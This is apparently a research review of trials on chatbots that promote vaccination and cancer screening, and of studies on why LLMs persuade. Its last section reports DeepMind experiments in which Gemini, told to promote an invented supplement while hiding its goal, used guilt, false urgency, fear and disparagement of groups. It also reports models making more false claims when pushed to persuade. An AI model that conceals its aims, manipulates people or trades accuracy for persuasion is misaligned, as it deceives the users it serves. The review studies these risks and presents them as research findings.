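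A chatbot also sent the comparison group a three-minute video once a month. The videos were by the same doctor and covered the same main facts as the government's campaign, and project staff answered questions within a day. A year after the programme ended, 29.4% of the hybrid chatbot group had got the vaccine, compared with 18.7% of the comparison group, and all those vaccinated had receipts. This is about one extra vaccination for every nine people, although the data are compatible with anything from one in five to one in 48. Dropout was similar, at 16.6% and 13.4%. The percentages are of everyone originally assigned.

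The other LLM study also took place in Hong Kong, but it was small and not randomised. Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*, gave 45 people aged 65 or over a month's access to GPT-4o, linked to a database of prepared answers about the flu vaccine. After three months, 15 of the 45 had been vaccinated, compared with 8 of 55 people in a separate survey who had no access to the chatbot. After adjustment, the chatbot group's odds of vaccination were 2.7 times as high (confidence interval 1.01 to 7.35), which was barely significant. People who agree to try a vaccine chatbot may already be more interested in vaccination. Some participants never got past the login page, and one man didn't use the chatbot because his children weren't there to help.

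A rule-based chatbot produced by far the largest difference. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, studied 610 people of Pakistani, Indian or Nepali origin in Hong Kong. Their app sent prewritten messages in English, Urdu or Nepali twice a week for four weeks. It also explained how to book a vaccination and could connect people to trained assistants of the same ethnicity. The comparison group received only their community centre's usual services, such as translation and legal support, and got the app later. Three months after the programme, according to vaccination records, 68.0% of the app group had got a flu vaccine, compared with 2.0% of the comparison group.

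This result is hard to take at face value. The team designed the trial to detect a rise from 15% to 30%. They randomised six community centres rather than individuals, so each group contained only three centres. Unusually active staff at one centre, or a visit from a vaccination team, could have shifted the result a great deal. The researchers adjusted their statistics for the small number of centres, but no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the app from the effect of where people were recruited.

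### Chatbots against reminders in Argentina

In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Brown, Barrera and colleagues tested a chatbot against an ordinary reminder (*A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, 2024). They randomly assigned 249,705 adults in Chaco, a poor province in north-eastern Argentina, to a WhatsApp chatbot, a single one-way WhatsApp message or no message. All were due another COVID-19 vaccine dose.

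The chatbot was rule-based, and people replied by choosing from menus. It used government records to tell them they were eligible, found their nearest vaccination centre, asked them to choose a time and place, reminded them the day before and sent a map link. Its designers did not try to change anyone's opinion of vaccines. They had interviewed local people and found that many did not know when or where they could get a dose.

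According to health ministry records, 0.7% of people who got no message had their next dose within four weeks. The one-way message raised this by 0.57 percentage points and the chatbot by 1.56. For every 100 people, the chatbot produced about one more vaccination than the one-way message. The effect was small, but each additional vaccination cost only an estimated $46. Because the outcome came from a register, the results include people who ignored the chatbot.

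Only 25% of people responded to the chatbot's first message, and 3,705 of the 83,235 assigned to the chatbot (4.5%) completed every step up to choosing a date. Some of the benefit may have come from the first message alone, which told people that they personally were eligible.

### Chatbots against human support

A health service may also want to know whether a chatbot can replace some of its staff. In *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 531 men who have sex with men in Hong Kong to one of two versions of an HIV self-testing service. Both promoted self-testing with a video and supplied free kits. In one, trained staff guided the men through the test by live chat or video call and counselled them. In the other, a chatbot guided them and gave standard counselling as texts and videos, using language-processing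 software to handle what they typed.

Within six months, 81.2% of the chatbot group and 85.7% of the staff-supported group reported testing themselves. The researchers had decided in advance to count the chatbot as no worse if they could rule out a shortfall of 10 points or more. It narrowly met that standard, with a confidence interval from 9.8 points worse to 0.8 points better. The chatbot also cost less per person tested ($140 against $157), and a larger share of those who tested received counselling (91.2% against 62.6%). The researchers suggest this may be because the chatbot was always available, while staff worked by appointment during office hours, and because some men may have found it less embarrassing to answer a program's questions about sex.

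The trial had no group without the service, so it can't show how much testing either version caused. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier trial of the staff-supported service in which 87.9% of men who got the service tested themselves, compared with 2.3% of those who got only general encouragement to test. The free kit and the support probably account for most of that difference, and the chatbot took over only the support.

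The systematic review *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* reports that an AI chatbot did worse than peer outreach at promoting PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, among adolescent men who have sex with men. Fewer of those in the chatbot group scheduled a clinic visit or started the medicine.

### Practical help or a change of mind?

The table shows how much the systems and their comparison groups varied.

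| Trial | Kind of chatbot | What the comparison group received | Outcome | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | LLM (GPT-4) with a checked database | Usual local promotion | HPV vaccine received or booked | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, pneumococcal | Hybrid of scripts and stored answers | Monthly videos, with staff to answer questions | Vaccination | 29.4% | 18.7% |
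| Wang and colleagues, flu (not randomised) | LLM (GPT-4o) with prepared answers | Nothing | Vaccination | 15 of 45 people | 8 of 55 people |
| Wong and colleagues | Rule-based, with human back-up | Usual community services | Flu vaccination | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| Brown and colleagues | Rule-based, with menus | One reminder, or no message | Next COVID-19 dose | 2.3% | 1.3% with a reminder, 0.7% without |
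| Chen and colleagues | Scripted counselling with language processing | The same free kits, with human support | HIV self-test | 81.2% | 85.7% |

In the two LLM studies, attitudes mostly did not change along with behaviour, which suggests that the chatbots did not work mainly by changing minds. Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate before they saw the chatbot, so many of them needed help acting on that willingness more than persuasion. According to LSHTM, the research team emphasises that cost, long waits and uneven access often influence behaviour more than hesitancy does. In the GPT-4o flu study, the share of people who intended to get vaccinated rose from 40% to 67% in a month, but participants' views of the danger of flu and the benefits and side effects of the vaccine did not change significantly.

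In the pneumococcal trial, the chatbot may also have been better at getting people who were already considering the vaccine to have it than at persuading those who had ruled it out. A year later, 84 people in the hybrid chatbot group still had no intention of getting the vaccine, against 95 in the comparison group. The gap was wider among those who intended to get it at some point but had not done so, with 30 in the chatbot group and 46 in the comparison group. However, the published totals do not show how individuals moved from one stage to the next.

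A trial in which people spent weeks discussing their doubts had less lasting results. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Most had already had three doses, many because a government or employer required it. The assistant combined five weekly lessons with a chatbot that followed a structured motivational interviewing dialogue and used language processing to interpret replies. The comparison group got weekly links to government web pages and the same kind of quizzes.

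The assistant did not significantly reduce hesitancy, the main outcome. Readiness to take a vaccine was higher straight after the programme, at 4.5 out of 10 against 3.1 in the comparison group (d = 0.52). The difference was no longer significant at three months and had almost vanished by six, after readiness fell in the assistant group and rose in the comparison group. Li and colleagues also removed "30% top outliers" from the outcome data, an unusual step that weakens confidence in the positive findings. They did not measure vaccination, so it is unknown whether the brief gain led anyone to get vaccinated. One participant wanted the assistant to contact the hospital and make appointments for elderly users. Another complained that its conversations were long and repetitive.

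Persuasion may still have contributed in the other trials, because their measures could have missed it. Hou's team put "willing" and "strongly willing" parents in one category, so a move from one to the other would not have counted as a change. Safety and side effects, rather than logistics, were the most common topic of parents' questions. 89% of users asked about them, and they made up 24% of all questions, compared with 13% for age and eligibility. A willing parent may need one reassuring answer about side effects before booking, and a survey of general attitudes might not detect the effect of that answer.

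The Hong Kong app for South Asian residents promoted flu and COVID-19 vaccines to the same people on the same schedule, so the two can be compared within a single trial. Confidence in both vaccines rose by about the same amount relative to the comparison group, and intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine was significantly higher straight after the programme. Yet only 2.3% of the app group got a COVID-19 vaccine, against 0.7% of the comparison group, and the difference could be due to chance. Wong and colleagues note that the pandemic was fading and that official guidance recommended further doses only for priority groups. Greater confidence, repeated messages and booking advice were apparently not enough to get people vaccinated when they saw little need for it.

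Even so, the app may have had an effect on COVID-19 vaccination that the trial was too small to detect. The difference of 1.6 percentage points is about the same size as the one in Argentina, which was detected in a sample 400 times larger. The survey answers also don't clearly support an explanation based on practical help. People who used the app did not report significantly fewer obstacles to vaccination than the comparison group, even though far more of them had got a flu vaccine.

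The effect of repeated contact is the hardest to separate from the rest. In Argentina, one message that people could not reply to produced over a third of the chatbot's total effect. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their regular reminders may have raised interest in the vaccine by themselves, and their figures give this some support. Chatbot records confirmed that 1,051 parents had talked to it, and 6.6% of them vaccinated or booked. Among the other 243 parents in the chatbot group, the rate was 9.5%. The difference could easily be chance, and some of the 243 probably used the chatbot through a relative or under details that did not match. But the trial does not show that parents who talked to the chatbot vaccinated or booked more often than parents who only received the links.

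Among confirmed users, those who returned more than twice were about twice as likely to vaccinate or book as those who used the chatbot once or twice (9.2% against 4.5%). The number of questions they asked made no detectable difference. Repeated contact may help, or parents who were already planning to vaccinate may have kept coming back to check details.

The pneumococcal trial is the exception because both groups received the same number of messages, so its chatbot's effect must have come from something other than extra reminders. The tailored videos, hospital details and instant answers all differed between the groups, and Wang and colleagues could not separate their effects. Instant answers probably weren't the whole explanation, since only 70 of the 187 people with access to them asked anything. The same paper cites a chatbot in Pakistan that answered caregivers' questions about childhood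 vaccines. Its users' children were no more likely than other children to get the pneumococcal vaccine.

There is also no evidence yet that LLM chatbots get more people vaccinated than scripted ones do. An earlier rule-based chatbot for flu vaccination in Hong Kong mainly sent videos matched to people's readiness to get vaccinated, and could not answer questions in real time. Wong and colleagues report that 50.5% of its users got the vaccine, compared with 35.5% of a control group. The rate in the later GPT-4o study was lower, at 33%, but that study had a shorter follow-up and covered a different flu season. No trial here randomly assigned people to an LLM or a scripted chatbot with the same reminders and booking help. Brown and colleagues planned to test their chatbot's functions separately, partly because each extra step gave people more support but also another chance to give up.

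## Studies of why a chatbot persuades: information, personalisation and empathy

A chatbot that raises someone's intent to take a stool test has usually supplied facts, picked ones that suit the person, sounded sympathetic and answered questions, all in the same conversation. Most health trials compare this whole package with a leaflet, so they can't show which part works. This matters to a health service because, if the facts alone persuade people, it could print them instead of providing a chatbot.

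These four possible causes lead to different predictions. If chatbots persuade mainly by giving relevant facts, a chatbot barred from using facts should mostly fail, and a good web page should persuade almost as well as a conversation. If tailoring matters most, an answer to the person's own objection should persuade more than an equally factual message written for everyone. If empathy makes people less defensive, a warm chatbot should persuade more than a cold one with the same arguments. If the exchange itself matters, a conversation should persuade more than a single message with the same content. So far, experiments provide stronger support for facts than for the other three causes, but the best of those experiments were about politics and conspiracy theories.

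### Facts and arguments

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued against it, and rated their belief again. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2. To find out why the conversations reduced belief, the researchers removed possible causes one at a time. In some versions, people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, thought they were having a debate, or got replies about half the usual length. None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when the model was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although it could still call the theory false.

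The first experiment could have missed a smaller loss, such as a fifth of the effect, because each altered version had 127 to 164 people, roughly enough to detect a halving.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. According to their July 2025 preprint (*Science* published the final version that December), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The team told each model to use one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Models that focused on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. That basic instruction also outperformed two well-known techniques, moral reframing (tying an argument to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a campaigning method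 built on long, respectful conversations).

Across the eight strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across everything the team varied. But the team did not randomise the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write longer or more confident replies, so adding a claim would not necessarily add 0.3 points of persuasion.

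The health trials fit this explanation only in part. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, another version of their paper on the HPV trial, had GPT-4o-mini score every sentence for 23 persuasive tactics on a four-step scale from none to high. The official pages averaged 2.07 for evidence-based information and the chatbots 1.12. For empathy, the pages scored 0.04 and the chatbots 0.61. The pages nevertheless raised parents' intent at least as much as either chatbot did, which suggests that a text can persuade with plenty of evidence and almost no sympathy. (Scoring by sentence does favour the pages somewhat, because a chatbot's polite remarks lower its average without removing any facts.)

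Facts alone are a weaker explanation for the result of the bowel cancer trial, in which a single message from GPT-4.1 raised intent to take a stool test more than the *JAMA* page it drew on. Sehgal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the AI messages for 49 tactics on a scale from 0 to 3. Social norms, mainly references to family responsibility and other people's example, averaged 2.06, while facts averaged only 1.41. Some of the message's advantage may have come from social pressure or from its simpler language. The *JAMA* page wasn't labelled, so the scores don't show how its tactics differed.

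### Empathy

In the HPV trial, parents whose chatbot spent more of the conversation on personal, empathetic remarks tended to finish with lower intent to vaccinate, even after adjustment for their initial intent. This is weak evidence for making health chatbots colder.

Sehgal and colleagues analysed 449 conversations in three ways, with conflicting results. They first combined the 23 tactics into six broader dimensions, one of which ran from evidence at one end to personalised empathy at the other. Intent was higher in conversations nearer the evidence end, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p was between 0.05 and 0.1). They then analysed each tactic separately. Empathy was again associated with lower intent, but so was evidence-based information, by about 14 points for each step on the scale. Personal stories had the largest positive association with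 intent, but the chatbots hardly ever told them, so this estimate is based on very little data.

The third analysis scored the conversations for motivational interviewing. Each one-step increase in affirmation was associated with about 10 points more intent, and each one-step increase in sharing knowledge with about 8. The scoring instructions defined affirmation as validating the parent's concerns or acknowledging their strengths, and empathy as acknowledging the parent's concerns as valid. Affirmation and empathy had opposite associations with intent in the same conversations, even though the two behaviours are nearly identical.

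The most likely explanation is that the chatbots were reacting to the parents. A parent who tells a frightening story about side effects will get more sympathy than one who asks where to book, and will probably also end up less willing. One tactic in the second analysis was offering to return to the subject later if the parent wasn't ready to decide. Intent was about 18 points lower for each step up in this tactic, presumably because chatbots made the offer to parents who had already said no. Sehgal and colleagues warn that participants' replies shaped what the chatbots wrote, and that the analysis cannot separate this from the parents' underlying motivation.

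The bowel cancer trial was supposed to involve more empathy, because its prompt included a ten-step guide to motivational interviewing, but the prompt had limited success. Sehgal and colleagues coded the 220 conversations and found that the chatbot drew out concrete details from the person in 80% of its turns and taught them something in 65%. It reassured people that their reactions were normal in about half of its turns and asked about emotions in 22%. It brought out the person's values in only 4% and invited them to consider another perspective in about 1%. A human counsellor would be expected to do much more of both, so the trial was a weak test of motivational interviewing.

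Participants found both AI formats more empathetic than the *JAMA* page, but neither format raised intent to get a colonoscopy more than the page did. Among people who had become willing to get screened, 26 said the chatbot's human-like quality had convinced them and 22 mentioned its accuracy or information. These comments are only suggestive, because people can misjudge why they changed their minds.

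*Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with counts of empathy. In the study, 149 American students used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. Their misconceptions about flu vaccination fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, while those about climate change stayed at 2.20. Empathy appeared in 52% of the flu conversations and 6% of the climate ones, but this may not explain the different results. The students had fewer misconceptions about climate change to begin with, and the conversations differed in other ways too. For example, appeals to expert consensus appeared in 44% of the flu conversations and 92% of the climate ones.

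The coding of empathy was also very loose. The paper's example of empathy from the flu conversations, a statement that some people commonly have mild symptoms after the vaccine, is mostly information. ChatGPT gave explanations in every conversation, so the study could not compare conversations with and without them. The study also had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

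Experiments that vary a chatbot's manner are more informative. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people in the UK a fictional decision about a city's flood defences. Experts recommended setting aside money for risks, and an assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. Both versions of the assistant used the same arguments, but one added friendly greetings, praise and emojis. This warm version lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the neutral one. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, though they didn't test this. Emojis and praise are a superficial form of warmth, and a parent worried about a child might respond differently to real attention.

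*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and personality. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic they found it, but didn't consistently change their decisions about donating. Costello and colleagues likewise found that larger drops in conspiracy belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. That analysis is correlational and has the same weakness as the one from the HPV trial, but here it agrees with an experiment in which removing the facts removed most of the effect.

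### Personalisation and its different meanings

Studies of personalised persuasion seem to contradict each other, partly because they use "personalised" to mean different things. For example, a hypothetical 52-year-old bus driver might keep putting off a stool test because he finds the idea disgusting. A message fitted to his demographics might mention the risk of bowel cancer for men in their fifties. If he is orderly, one fitted to his personality might present the test as a job to tick off. A chatbot given his occupation could compare screening with servicing a bus before it breaks down. None of these addresses his disgust, but a chatbot told about it would explain how little contact with the sample the kit requires. One with a record of earlier conversations would also avoid repeating that explanation.

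Several findings suggest that personalisation makes a large difference to persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated with GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the personal information added.

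In 2024, Matz and colleagues matched AI-written messages, including some about health, to people's psychological profiles, according to *Tailored to you* (2026). *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) counts this work among studies in which people perceived personalised messages as more persuasive than generic ones. But a message can seem more persuasive than another without having more effect on what people plan to do. In the bowel cancer trial, participants rated the single AI message as more effective than the *JAMA* page, but it raised intent to have a colonoscopy no more than the page did.

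Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot was given the participant's stated preferences. In a later analysis, personalisation came out as the most effective strategy, but the experiments had no comparison group that received non-personalised answers. A fourth experiment included such a group, and there was no significant difference between the groups.

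Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most precise estimate of how much personalisation adds to persuasion. They tried three methods, which included adding a person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, and training a model on those and on facts such as age, gender and party. A typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, and personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to the effect (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). None of the methods added more than one point.

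Answering a person's objection may still help. Even the models without personal data could respond to what people typed during the conversation, so the experiment measured how much more persuasive a model becomes when it has information about someone in advance. *Just the Facts* has a related gap. Every version that argued with evidence also had the participant's own reasons to work from, so Costello's team never tested a chatbot that used good facts about the wrong objection.

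Personalisation can make a message less persuasive, even when the personal details are right. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, donation appeals written for the wrong kind of reader consistently raised less money than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. Yazan and colleagues tested an assistant that used correct personal details, explaining its arguments through comparisons with the person's job, studies or hobbies. Without added warmth, this tailoring reduced the assistant's persuasive effect by about 7 points. An assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as a plain one. The comparisons added about 21 words to each answer and contained nothing about the budget, so they may have distracted from the arguments.

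Supporters of personalisation can reply that these studies used the wrong personal details. Yazan's team cites Teeny and Matz, who argue that there is no reason to expect a gain from matching a message to a trait the person doesn't care about. On this view, researchers should use deeper characteristics, such as personality or moral values. The objection is reasonable for demographic targeting but applies less well to Hackenburg's study, where the models had people's own reasons for their opinions.

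The health trials provide little direct evidence on whether personalisation makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the HPV trial, the chatbots knew which reason for not vaccinating each parent had rated as most important, yet Sehgal and colleagues found that they did no better than official pages written for everyone. But the chatbots and the pages differed in much more than personalisation. In the bowel cancer trial, GPT-4.1 had seven personal details in both AI groups, so no group read an AI message written without them. The article recommends "demographically tailored" messages to health systems, but an untailored message from the same model might have worked just as well. Among people who found the single message convincing, 19 mentioned its personal relevance and 34 its motivation and reassurance.

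The older research on tailored leaflets gives more reason to expect some benefit in health. Noar and colleagues found a small average advantage with a much simpler technology than a chatbot, and many of those leaflets addressed people's own obstacles to changing. A chatbot that addresses the bus driver's worry might do better than one given only his age, but none of the studies above compared the two.

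### Conversation or a single message

Hackenburg's team found that talking with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points (41%) more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). After a month, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained.

Two other experiments found no clear advantage for dialogue over a single message. *Just the Facts* reports that one message tailored to the participant's own reasons reduced conspiracy beliefs about as well as a full dialogue. In the bowel cancer trial, a 642-word message produced gains close to the chatbot's, but the trial was too imprecise to show that the two were equally effective.

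The length of the message may explain much of this disagreement. The conversations in Hackenburg's study lasted nine minutes on average, while 200 words take about a minute to read. People who talked with the model had time to see many more facts and to raise their own objections. A longer message that addresses those objections could have much of the same benefit. If so, a conversation may help mainly by revealing what a person is worried about, which a health service could also learn from a short questionnaire.

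The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, however, because Costello's team roughly halved the length of the chatbot's replies without a substantial loss of effect. Perhaps a few facts that bear directly on someone's reasons are enough when the belief is as specific as a conspiracy theory, while a broad policy question leaves more room for additional arguments.

### When persuasion reduces accuracy

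If facts persuade, a chatbot pushed to persuade may make more factual claims than it can get right. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI model that could search the web, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

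Changes to the models themselves often had the same effect. The first two rows of the table cover versions of Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that anyone can download and modify. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the reply it predicts will be most persuasive | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
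| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the largest Llama 3.1 to make up information, compared with telling it to use facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. A model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the team found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. Errors seem to be a by-product of producing a lot of information. The second row shows that training can make a model more accurate without making it more or less persuasive. A health service might therefore be able to insist on accuracy without losing much persuasiveness.

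Aiming only for persuasion would be risky. The researchers estimated from their data that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation they studied.

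The HPV and bowel cancer trials found far fewer errors. HPV vaccination is well documented and official sources largely agree on it, so a model is less likely to make up claims than when it argues about housing policy or immigration. The bowel cancer prompt for the single message also prohibited false information. None of the health trials varied the pressure on a chatbot to persuade, so it's unknown how quickly accuracy would fall as that pressure increased. A vaccine chatbot could also make errors on questions the standard leaflet doesn't cover, such as one about a child's rare illness.

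### From politics to health

The estimates for information, personalisation and accuracy come mainly from Hackenburg's political experiments, which included healthcare only as a public policy issue. Participants reported whether they agreed with a statement and could change their answer without consequence, whereas a person who agrees to a colonoscopy has to take laxatives and miss a day's work.

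One meta-analysis included both subjects but can't establish how they differ. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference was almost zero (g = 0.02, a measure very similar to Cohen's d), with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The human messages were typically more vivid and emotional and the AI messages more analytical, so they may have been similarly persuasive for different reasons.

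When Hölbling and colleagues looked at subject, format and model separately, none made a significant difference. When they analysed all three together, LLMs did better relative to humans in health than in politics, and better in conversation than in single messages. But that analysis estimated the effects of five differences from only 12 results, and the team warns that it may have fitted noise. All four health results came from single messages, so the apparent advantage of conversation comes entirely from five conversations about politics or a quiz. Two of the four health results also measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their plans.

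The conspiracy experiments may be closer to vaccine hesitancy, since some parents' objections rest on specific false claims that evidence can answer. In the HPV trial, parents rated side effects as their most important reason for not vaccinating (70 out of 100), followed by the view that vaccination was a family decision (68). A chatbot can correct a mistaken belief about side effects, but it can't use facts to show parents that they shouldn't discuss the decision with their family first.

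## Experiments in which the chatbot is told to mislead or manipulate

Whoever runs a chatbot writes its system prompt, and they may not want it to be honest. Several research teams have therefore written prompts that tell a model to use manipulative tactics, promote a false belief or give false health information. In the one such experiment that involved a health choice, the manipulative chatbot changed more people's preferences than one-sided written reviews did, but it did not get significantly more of them to spend money. In experiments on conspiracy theories, chatbots strengthened false beliefs roughly as easily as they weakened them, unless their instructions required them to be accurate.

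### Two invented supplements and a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025. Each person did a task about public policy, investment or health. The 3,189 people in the health task believed they were trying out a new AI health platform.

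Participants chose sleep, digestion or inflammation and read about two supplements for it, both invented by the researchers. In each pair, one supplement worked better and the other carried less risk. For example, one sleeping tablet sent 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes to work and might fail on a stressful day, but people woke up clear-headed. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, with one supplement at each end.

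The researchers then split them at random into three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges, not knowing that it had the goal of promoting one of the supplements. In one group, the system prompt told it to pursue this goal with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency (the "manipulative chatbot"). In the other, the prompt gave it the same goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, even though it was concealing its goal (the "goal-only chatbot").

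The control group turned over cards showing what looked like comments from a focus group. Three comments praised the promoted supplement and three criticised its rival. The control was strong because the cards were as one-sided as the chatbots.

Everyone then marked their preference again. They could also spend a fifth of their bonus payment on a three-day trial supply of the supplement they had chosen, or the whole bonus on a seven-day supply. Finally, they could ask to consult a health adviser about the supplement.

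### Preferences changed, but purchases did not

The researchers counted a preference as flipped if someone who had favoured the rival supplement crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was undecided or already favoured the promoted supplement moved at least half the remaining distance towards it. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the outcome was more common with the chatbot than with the cards. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

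| Outcome in the health task | Manipulative chatbot | Goal-only chatbot | Cards | Odds ratio, manipulative chatbot against cards | Odds ratio, goal-only chatbot against cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference flipped | 55.1% | 40.7% | 46.3% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Preference strengthened | 58.7% | 50.0% | 57.7% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial supply | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |
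| Agreed to consult an adviser | 21.4% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |

The manipulative chatbot flipped more preferences than either the cards (six short reviews) or the goal-only chatbot. Compared with the cards, it produced about one extra flip for every 11 people who initially favoured the rival. The goal-only chatbot, which was Gemini without instructions to manipulate, strengthened significantly fewer preferences than the cards did. It also flipped fewer, although that difference could be due to chance.

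Neither chatbot had a significant effect on purchases or on requests for advice. Only about one person in ten bought a trial supply, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The number of buyers also wouldn't show whether a chatbot changed which supplement people bought, because each person was offered the one they had chosen. Requests for an adviser are even harder to interpret, since someone who asks for a second opinion may be protecting themselves from manipulation.

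A flip was not necessarily a bad decision, because neither supplement was clearly better. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot could talk someone out of a treatment they need. Some laws on manipulation apply only to harm that serious. Results also varied by country. In the health task, participants in India were more likely than those in other countries to commit money or ask for an adviser, even though their preferences strengthened less often.

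### Was health really the hardest subject?

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the study, reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people on health topics. This is true in the comparison with the cards, where the manipulative chatbot's odds of flipping someone's view were 3.44 times those of the cards in the investment task, 2.10 times in public policy and 1.42 times in health.

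But the cards were unusually persuasive in the health task, where they flipped 46% of the people who started on the other side, compared with 35% in investment and 31% in public policy. The manipulative chatbot flipped 55% in health, 65% in investment and about 49% in public policy. By that measure, people resisted it no more on health than on public policy. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger cards may partly explain why the chatbot's advantage over them was smaller in health. They suggest that comments from supposed fellow users may have been more appealing than the analysts' opinions and search summaries on the other cards.

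Participants also found Gemini less helpful and more repetitive in the health task than in the other two. They rated its helpfulness on health at 3.2 out of 5 when it was manipulative and 2.7 when it was not, compared with about 4 in the other tasks. The researchers think the model's built-in safeguards on health may have kept it close to the information in its prompt, which would have made the conversation dull. If so, its weak results on health reflect how Google had trained this model, and a model with looser safeguards might get stronger results.

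King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind was also testing its own company's model, but it has released the materials so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers also counted how often Gemini used eight manipulative cues, but only in the public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the manipulative chatbot's replies and in 8.8% of replies from the goal-only chatbot, which had not been asked to use any. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or disparaging another group of people.

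These rates are approximate because another language model judged the replies. This automated judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear-cut examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On a small sample of the harder replies, experts and laypeople agreed about as often as chance would produce (−0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between experts and the judge was also close to chance, at 0.15. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too large for these errors to explain.

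In the public policy task, both the manipulative chatbot and the goal-only chatbot changed more views than the cards did. The manipulative chatbot used cues more than three times as often, but it did not do significantly better than the goal-only chatbot on any of the four outcomes. This may be because some cues put people off. People whose chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards its position, while those whose chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. Adding all eight cues together would hide these differences.

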